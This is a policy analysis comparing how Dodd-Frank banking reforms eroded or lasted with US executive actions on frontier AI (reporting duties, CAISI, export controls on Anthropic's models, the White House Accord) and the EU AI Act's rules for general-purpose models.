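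The CFPB has survived two Supreme Court cases and a determined attempt to close it, but it does little of the work Congress created it to do. A House committee voted in September 2026 to put it on annual appropriations, but the Democrats' victory in both chambers in November makes such a law unlikely after January. The statute is intact, so a later president could rebuild the bureau, and state attorneys general can enforce much of the same law in the meantime. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes other public enforcers and private lawyers taking the bureau's place, though the firm defends lenders and so has some interest in telling them they are still at risk. Private lawyers can sue after the fact, but they can't send examiners into a lender before anyone complains, as the bureau can.

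### The 50-billion-dollar line

Dodd-Frank required the Fed to set stricter standards for capital, cash reserves, risk management and failure planning at every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress wrote that threshold into the statute without tying it to inflation or the size of the economy, so it applied to more banks as they grew.

Regional banks led the lobbying for a higher threshold. The largest Wall Street banks had little to gain from one, since they would be above any plausible threshold. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee in 2015 that his bank, which then had about $40 billion in assets, posed little risk and would have to divert money from lending to compliance once it crossed the threshold. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of regulation, also said from 2014 that the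 threshold was too low, as did Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes. Frank later joined the board of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit from a higher threshold.

In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have undone much of Dodd-Frank, but the Senate never voted on it. A narrower bill, which raised the size threshold and eased rules for small community banks, passed the Senate in March 2018 by 67 votes to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favour. Trump signed it in May.

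The 2018 law divided banks into three bands by size. Banks under $100 billion were freed from the stricter standards at once, while banks above $250 billion remained subject to them. For banks in between, the standards would mostly lapse after 18 months, but the Fed could keep or restore them where it saw a risk to the financial system or to the bank itself. In 2019 the Fed used this power to keep lighter standards for the middle band. Most of these banks would face its stress test every two years instead of annually, and those with little short-term market funding no longer had to meet the main rule on cash reserves.

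Silicon Valley Bank's parent then grew from about 71 billion dollars of assets at the end of 2019 to 211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Over 90% of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. On 9 March 2023 they took out 42 billion dollars, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

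Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure, which the Fed published that April. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors, who had found serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. He also concluded that the 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. The most specific evidence concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to meet 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Barr's team estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

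Critics of this conclusion, including Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 rules, point out that the 2018 law still allowed the Fed to apply stricter standards to any bank above 100 billion dollars. Supervisors also already knew about the bank's exposure to interest rates. An earlier stress test might have missed the problem, because the Fed's severe scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall. And the bank expected customers to withdraw another 100 billion dollars on 10 March, which no ordinary reserve would have covered.

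The higher threshold probably made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause. Supervisors would have found a breach of the cash rule in December hard to ignore, but it would have given them only about three months to act. Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in the same weeks, were also in the middle band, but their failures are not strong evidence against the 2018 law. Neither had a holding company, so the Fed's stricter standards for holding companies would not have applied to them even with the threshold at 50 billion.

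Silicon Valley Bank also grew faster than stricter rules could take effect. The Fed measured size as an average over four quarters and then gave banks time to prepare, so a bank that passed 100 billion dollars in 2021 would have faced its first Fed stress test in 2024. Congress did not lower the threshold after the failures. In July 2023 regulators proposed tougher capital rules for every bank above 100 billion dollars, but they abandoned that version under heavy industry lobbying.

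### Stress tests, resolution plans and the Volcker rule

The duties on the largest banks have lasted better than the threshold. In a stress test, the Fed invents a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses over the following nine quarters, and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital. Since 2020 the result has also set part of the bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

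buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends

The ratios are capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% in the stress test and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of those assets, its buffer is 3.5%. The bank must hold the buffer on top of the ordinary minimum, and the buffer is never less than 2.5%.

This link gives the test its force, but it also gave banks a strong reason to attack it. The 2018 law had already dropped one of the three required scenarios and exempted smaller banks. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed, arguing that it should not set binding requirements with models it kept secret. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and take comments on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then check the Fed's work, but banks could also arrange their holdings to do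 well on a test they had seen in advance.

A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how a bank could go through bankruptcy without a bailout. The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, judge the plans and can penalise a bank that doesn't fix a bad one. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, and that December they restricted Wells Fargo's growth in some businesses until it produced a better plan. Since 2019 the largest banks have filed every two years instead of annually, and most American banks with less than 250 billion dollars in assets no longer file under this rule.

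The Volcker rule bars banks from proprietary trading (trading for their own profit instead of for customers) and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. It shows how much can still be contested after a law passes. Congress left five agencies to define proprietary trading, which is hard to tell apart from holding securities that customers may want to buy. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) reports that 488 companies and groups lobbied on Dodd-Frank in the first quarter of 2011. By September 2013, 280 of the law's deadlines for new rules had passed, and the agencies had missed 61% of them.

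The agencies finished the Volcker rule that December, and banks had to comply from July 2015. Several of the largest had already closed or spun off their trading desks. The ban is still law, but Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and the agencies loosened the rule's restrictions on trading in 2019 and on funds in 2020.

### Why reforms erode after enactment

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, offers a general account of these outcomes. It studies what he calls general-interest reforms, which are large changes to an existing policy that aim to benefit a broad public, often at the expense of a well-organised group. Such reforms are hard to keep because each citizen gains a little and soon stops paying attention, while the firms that lost a great deal keep lobbying. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, so that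 the old interests can't simply regroup and new ones come to depend on the change.

Airline deregulation is the clearest success. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' routes and fares, which protected the established airlines from competition. Congress lifted the controls and set the board to close at the end of 1984. After that, an airline that wanted its old protection back had no agency to ask. The airlines rebuilt their routes, fleets and prices around competition. Those that could not adapt merged or went bankrupt, and the survivors no longer shared an interest in the old system.

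The Tax Reform Act of 1986 began with more goodwill. Leaders of both parties supported it, and it closed dozens of tax breaks and used the money to lower rates for millions of people. But it left unchanged the congressional committees and procedures that had produced the tax breaks, and lobbyists went back to them. President George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the act passed, pushed for new breaks himself. Taxpayers with slightly lower rates did not organise to stop this. Thorndike, writing for Tax Notes on the act's 25th anniversary, made much the same point, that the act changed tax policy but not tax politics.

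Patashnik's cases suggest that whether a constraining reform lasts depends on whether it dismantles the institutions through which the losers used to get their way, whether firms invest so heavily in adapting to the new rules that going back would cost them money, and whether anyone with resources gains enough from the reform to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer note that when a reform with thinly spread benefits lasts, its defenders are often service providers who earn money from it.

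| Reform | Old power base dismantled? | Did firms invest in the new rules? | Defenders with resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation | Yes | Heavily | Airlines that did well under competition | Lasted |
| 1986 tax reform | No | Little | Few | Eroded |
| CFPB | No | Yes, in its mortgage rules | Staff union, state attorneys general | Survives, with little enforcement |
| 50-billion-dollar line | No | Somewhat | Few | Raised fivefold |
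| Stress tests and resolution plans for the largest banks | No | Heavily | The Fed, until recently | Survive in lighter form |
| Volcker rule | No | Partly | Few | Survives, with more exceptions |

The CFPB's mortgage rules are the best example of industry investment in Dodd-Frank. When payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding, associations of mortgage bankers, home builders and estate agents filed a Supreme Court brief supporting neither side. They warned that throwing out the bureau's existing rules could disrupt the housing market, because lenders had built their loans and systems around them. Many of these firms did not much like the bureau. They wanted its rules to stay valid but did not necessarily want it to keep its staff, and their support for the rules did nothing to protect the bureau in 2025.

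Patashnik and Zelizer applied the theory to Dodd-Frank in 2013, before most of these events. They judged that the law had left the financial industry's power base intact, and that banks wanted to dilute the law more than repeal it. They also asked whether politicians would still see a need for the rules if markets were booming ten years later. Their analysis held up well. In 2018, during a long boom, Congress raised the threshold but left most of the law in place.

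They were too pessimistic about the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. They thought it would probably need a Democratic victory in the 2016 election before its gains were secure. Trump won, but repeal failed in the Senate. By then, millions of people had insurance through the law. Congress did, however, repeal one part of it in 2018, a board meant to propose cuts in Medicare spending. The law's drafters had protected that board with unusual care, making its proposals take effect unless Congress passed an alternative. No one ever served on it, and hospitals and doctors wanted it repealed. The contrast supports the theory's emphasis on who benefits from a law over how cleverly its drafters protected it.

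The theory rests on only a few American cases whose outcomes were already known, and it is easy to find "investment" once a reform has survived. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) discusses the 1990s changes to government purchasing, a mixed case in which the old interest groups survived. Airline deregulation is also an awkward model for any law that adds duties. Competition enforced deregulation without an inspector, because an airline with high costs lost customers. But a bank that cuts its safety margins usually makes more money until something goes wrong, so the market works against the rule for years at a time.

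### New agencies and constraining reforms compared

Reforms that impose statutory duties hold up better under a hostile president than reforms that create an agency, because an agency needs money and a willing leader every year. The CFPB lost most of its enforcement work within a year and a half of Trump's return to office, while the largest banks still take stress tests and file resolution plans.

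Over a longer period, however, damage to an agency is easier to reverse than a higher threshold. The CFPB also slowed down under Mulvaney in 2018, then became active again under Chopra without a new law. Raising the threshold took a statute, and lowering it would take another, which Congress has not passed even after one of the largest bank failures in American history. An agency may still not recover fully, because experienced examiners who leave may not come back and the cut to the bureau's funding cap will constrain even a director who supports its work.

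Opponents have also fought the CFPB and the threshold in different ways. The fight over the CFPB has been loud and partisan since 2011, and neither side has given way. The fight over the threshold ended in a bipartisan vote to raise it, partly because Congress could give relief by changing a single number and experts agreed that the number was too low. A law is easier to weaken when even its supporters are uncomfortable with its threshold. If Congress had started at 100 billion dollars, or tied the figure to economic growth, the regional banks would have lost their best argument.

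Oversight bodies and the duties they enforce depend partly on each other. The Volcker rule needed five agencies to define it, and stress tests work only because the Fed has hundreds of specialists to run them. The Fed dates from 1913 and funds itself. Giving the work to an established body with its own money seems to have worked better here than giving it to a new one. An older regulator has more protection from politicians, but it also has closer relations with the firms it supervises, and the Fed chose lighter standards in 2019.

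### Where banks and AI developers differ

The United States has more than 4,000 banks, with some in nearly every congressional district, and dozens were close enough to the 50-billion-dollar threshold to care about it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most are in a few states, so a coalition of mid-sized developers asking for a higher compute threshold would be much smaller than the regional banks' coalition. Start-ups that expect to cross the threshold later, and their investors, could partly make up for this by lobbying too, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it reached 50 billion dollars.

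The government also has money at stake in banks because it insures deposits. It first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the insurance fund about 20 billion dollars. This exposure gives even a president who dislikes regulation some reason to keep examiners inside banks, where they have worked for generations. No comparable fund pays when an AI model causes harm, and no government has a long-established corps of AI examiners. Dismantling the old regulator secured airline deregulation, but that step is not available for AI, which has no old regulator. AI developers' power comes from their money, their expertise and the government's wish to use their models.

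AI developers will probably also invest less in complying with their rules than banks did. Dodd-Frank led banks to close trading desks and reorganise subsidiaries, which is expensive to undo. A developer that only has to publish a safety framework and report incidents can return to its old practices within a week. Duties that change how a company works, such as securing model weights or testing for long periods before release, would create more of the sunk costs that Patashnik describes, though companies would also oppose them more strongly at the start. A developer that sells in both Europe and America also saves little by dropping a practice in one if the other still requires it.

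Outside firms that test and audit models are the best candidates for defenders with resources. If the law requires their services, they earn fees from it and have a reason to lobby for it. Nobody had a similar reason to defend the 50-billion-dollar threshold. But the firms' interest is in keeping audits compulsory, not necessarily in keeping them strict.

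## United States executive orders and export controls, 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed no law for frontier AI comparable to the Dodd-Frank Act. Since 2023, two presidents have instead made federal policy through executive orders, voluntary agreements and powers that Congress granted for other purposes. They adopted these measures quickly, but several soon ended.

### The 10^26 reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section required companies that were training a "dual-use foundation model", or planned to, to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe the training, who owned the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The requirement covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological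 sequences such as DNA. Commerce could replace these interim thresholds with a better definition, but never did.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% utilisation. Officials could therefore see from the cluster reports who was able to cross the threshold before anyone did.

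Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. Republican critics objected that a law about military supplies did not cover test results for commercial software, but no court ruled on the point. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to collect reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and have them cover training runs under way or planned within six months. BIS had not finished the rule when the administration changed.

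Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to end Biden's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. A finished regulation would probably have taken longer to remove, but the draft lapsed. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order because California and New York later put it in their statutes.

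### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an old agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The order had not created the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Congress has funded the institute but has never passed a law establishing it or defining its powers. The institute relied on NIST's existing authority to do research with companies when it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

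In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its work moved towards national security risks and the evaluation of foreign models. It is now listed on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September 2026 order directing agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

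The center still tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Going by Lewis's data, the institute was unlikely to last, since it had no statute behind it and soon faced a president of the other party. It probably survived because it can't compel developers to do anything, so they had no reason to lobby against it. They also get their models tested by people with access to classified information. The institute is also cheap. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post from a company that sells help with grant applications, puts its 2026 budget at 10 million dollars, the same as in the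 two previous years.

How well the center survived depends partly on how survival is defined. The British study of arm's-length agencies counts some name changes as endings, so it might record a closure here, and anyone using a narrower definition would still have to note the change of mission. The center is also weak for the role many people want it to play. An Atlantic Council analysis from July 2026 describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and recommends that it lead the evaluation of models.

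### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that opponents of regulation had assumed models would never become this powerful, and that Mythos made their position untenable. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose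 those partners together with officials.

Biden's order required developers to report on models above a public compute threshold, but it did not delay releases. Trump's order is voluntary and invites developers to wait before releasing models that meet a secret capability threshold. Testing capability avoids some weaknesses of using compute as a proxy, but developers can't determine for themselves whether a secret test will cover their models.

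Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's 30-day review comes before release to the trusted partners, and that the order sets no date for release to anyone else. Many press reports described it as a review before public release. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, and the cut to 30 reportedly helped win the industry's support.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on money that agencies already have.

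Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. This does not rule out an agency blocking a model. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The June 12 letter

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real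 time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, described the result as close to a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could also find them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

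According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later, tighter version, and agreed that they were extremely strong. This deserves some caution because it is the company's summary of CAISI's evaluation. It also leaves open whether the government had reason to worry on 12 June, before the tighter version existed.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the letter lifting them, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return: to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic also published commitments to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government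 testing. The June order had described early access as voluntary.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use under the export regulations to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such letters take effect at once, without a published proposal or public comments. BIS had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used one to control access to an AI model.

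Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the Commerce Department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries but applied it to foreigners from all countries, and did not explain which military uses it meant. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

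Deciding what counts as an export is harder. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count as a release. But a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights. BIS has previously said that the mere possibility of access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

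The government could reply in two ways. It could argue that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the capability. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. That argument could justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

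Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while *Harvard Law Review* calls it novel and uncertain. The second view looks stronger for ordinary users, because in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

The Trump administration had also rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have helped its case. BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule that January, in the last days of Biden's term, and it put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list. Even that rule did not cover the use of a model over the internet.

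A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided. Such suits are difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies. A challenger mostly has to show that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the act altogether.

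### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, opened the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

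OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default and that cooperating was the fastest way to a wide release. The administration cleared the general launch on 8 July.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, as the June order required, but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even before the June order, Anthropic had told the European Commission that it needed American permission to share Mythos, according to people cited by PPC Land (2026).

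### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company promises

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
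- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The Accord is not a law or regulation, though it states that codifying its steps may make sense later. It names no government auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

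The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is a committee of senior officials that coordinates federal policy. Trump announced it on 4 October and said it would report to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Congress has given it no powers of its own over developers, so it depends on its members' agencies and on the companies' cooperation.

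The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six companies. Each company must "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each must also announce a timetable for its technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

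A signed contract would therefore meet the December deadline for auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four promises don't include publishing the findings. The government has no specific penalty for a company that misses the December date. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue firms that deceive the public, so a company that advertised its audits and never held them might face a case, but nobody has tried this with the Accord.

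### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the government now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) on the grounds that officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the model may be released to the public. Any company considering refusal has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 appeared, and added that the administration itself did not seem to know what a developer must do to get approval.

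The GPT-5.6 launch is the best evidence for this, because OpenAI held a finished product until officials cleared it. No legal order required the delay, and the claim that OpenAI complied because of the Fable 5 episode is an inference from the timing, though a reasonable one. The administration says it first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and imposed controls only when the company refused. If so, a White House request carried the threat of an order, at least in June. "Licensing" describes the effect well, but an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

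One argument for using export controls is speed. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the Commerce Department acted, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. If a model did give ordinary users a dangerous weapon, a delay of months would be unacceptable. The Atlantic Council also notes that BIS has decades of experience controlling software such as encryption tools. Anthropic's commitments show that the threat of controls gets results that a purely voluntary institute cannot. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

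Some supporters of existing powers want them used only for voluntary testing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours letting CAISI test new models a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. It opposes a compulsory checkpoint, arguing that any administration that inherits one will use it for political ends.

The Atlantic Council objects most to the secrecy. It accepts that some test details must stay classified but argues that companies can't plan around criteria they aren't allowed to see. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court over the designation when the government imposed the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls.

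The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that the government would use pre-approval to punish companies it dislikes, and that this danger is greater when the product produces speech. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are some evidence that the government was not pursuing only Anthropic. But OpenAI received a private request before launch rather than a public shutdown like Anthropic's.

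Export controls are also a crude tool for this job. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block one technique within a few days. The Atlantic Council adds that companies may stop reporting weaknesses if a report can lead to a shutdown. This is a serious drawback because voluntary testing depends on developers and their partners sharing what they find.

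Anthropic wants Congress to create a blocking power with clear rules and a fair process. Several bills now before Congress would do so.

### An old bureau's power and a new office

BIS would be much harder to remove than CAISI or the SI Force. Its powers come from a permanent 2018 statute, it has a large staff, and both parties use it against China. It would lose its power over AI models only if Congress amended that statute or a court ruled that using a model is not an export. A president could disband the SI Force with a single announcement, and a commerce secretary could fold CAISI back into NIST.

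Although the bureau is permanent, the AI rules it made or proposed have not lasted. It abandoned the reporting rule and rescinded the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, and the June 12 controls ended after 18 days.

| Measure | Legal basis | Use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty (October 2023) | Defense Production Act | Commerce began to collect reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
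| AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | NIST's general powers | Tests models by agreement | Survives as CAISI |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 2018 export control act | None before the compliance date | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | 2018 export control act, disputed | Took two models offline | Lifted after 18 days |
| Order 14409's framework (August 2026) | President's authority over agencies | Secret | In place, unpublished |
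| Accord (September 2026) | None | First deadlines on 31 December | Too new to judge |

The export controls on advanced chips have lasted much longer. BIS introduced them in October 2022, and they have survived a change of president, though amendments have both tightened and loosened them. They appear in published rules and apply to physical products that BIS can define by their performance. They also have political support, because many members of both parties want to slow China's progress in AI. None of that was true of the letter to Anthropic. The record suggests that broad political support and published rules do more to preserve a control than the age of the agency that issues it.

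An established power is also easier to revive than an abolished agency. Trump's officials dropped Biden's controls on model weights in May 2025 and used the same statute for a much broader restriction 13 months later. The next president would not need Congress to do the same on the first day in office, or to leave the power unused and let the Accord lapse. Developers will face the risk of a sudden order for as long as the statute lasts, and the public has no assurance that anyone will test the next model.

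## The European Union's AI Act and its AI Office

The US federal government has relied on executive orders and powers granted by older laws, but the European Union passed a statute. The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That chapter governs frontier developers, and so far it has stayed closer to schedule than the high-risk rules.

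### Which models the act covers

The model rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*).

Under the act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings heavier duties for its provider. The presumption rests on "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed. A provider above the threshold can therefore argue that its model falls short of the definition, but to rebut the presumption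 it has to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject arguments it finds poorly supported.

Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, but many newer models outperform it, so Meta could reasonably argue that it does not match the most advanced models. A company that has just trained its new flagship with 10^26 FLOP would find that much harder to argue.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold using criteria such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. Designation can start with an alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts that advises the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model or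 begin designation. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Experts dispute whether the 10^25 threshold still covers the right models. The Commission can change it by delegated act but has not yet done so. Dodd-Frank's 50-billion-dollar threshold was much harder to change.

### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content.

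Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The Commission's list of risks, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

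Releasing a model under an open licence removes some documentation duties, but only below the systemic-risk level (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory for all models. Models already on the market when the duties began, including Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

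Article 55 requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify what a good assessment looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties began.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. It requires a developer to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which the act itself does not do. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm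 to health, rights or property.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 are binding whether or not a company signs. A company that follows the code can rely on it to show compliance, and the Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance by other means.

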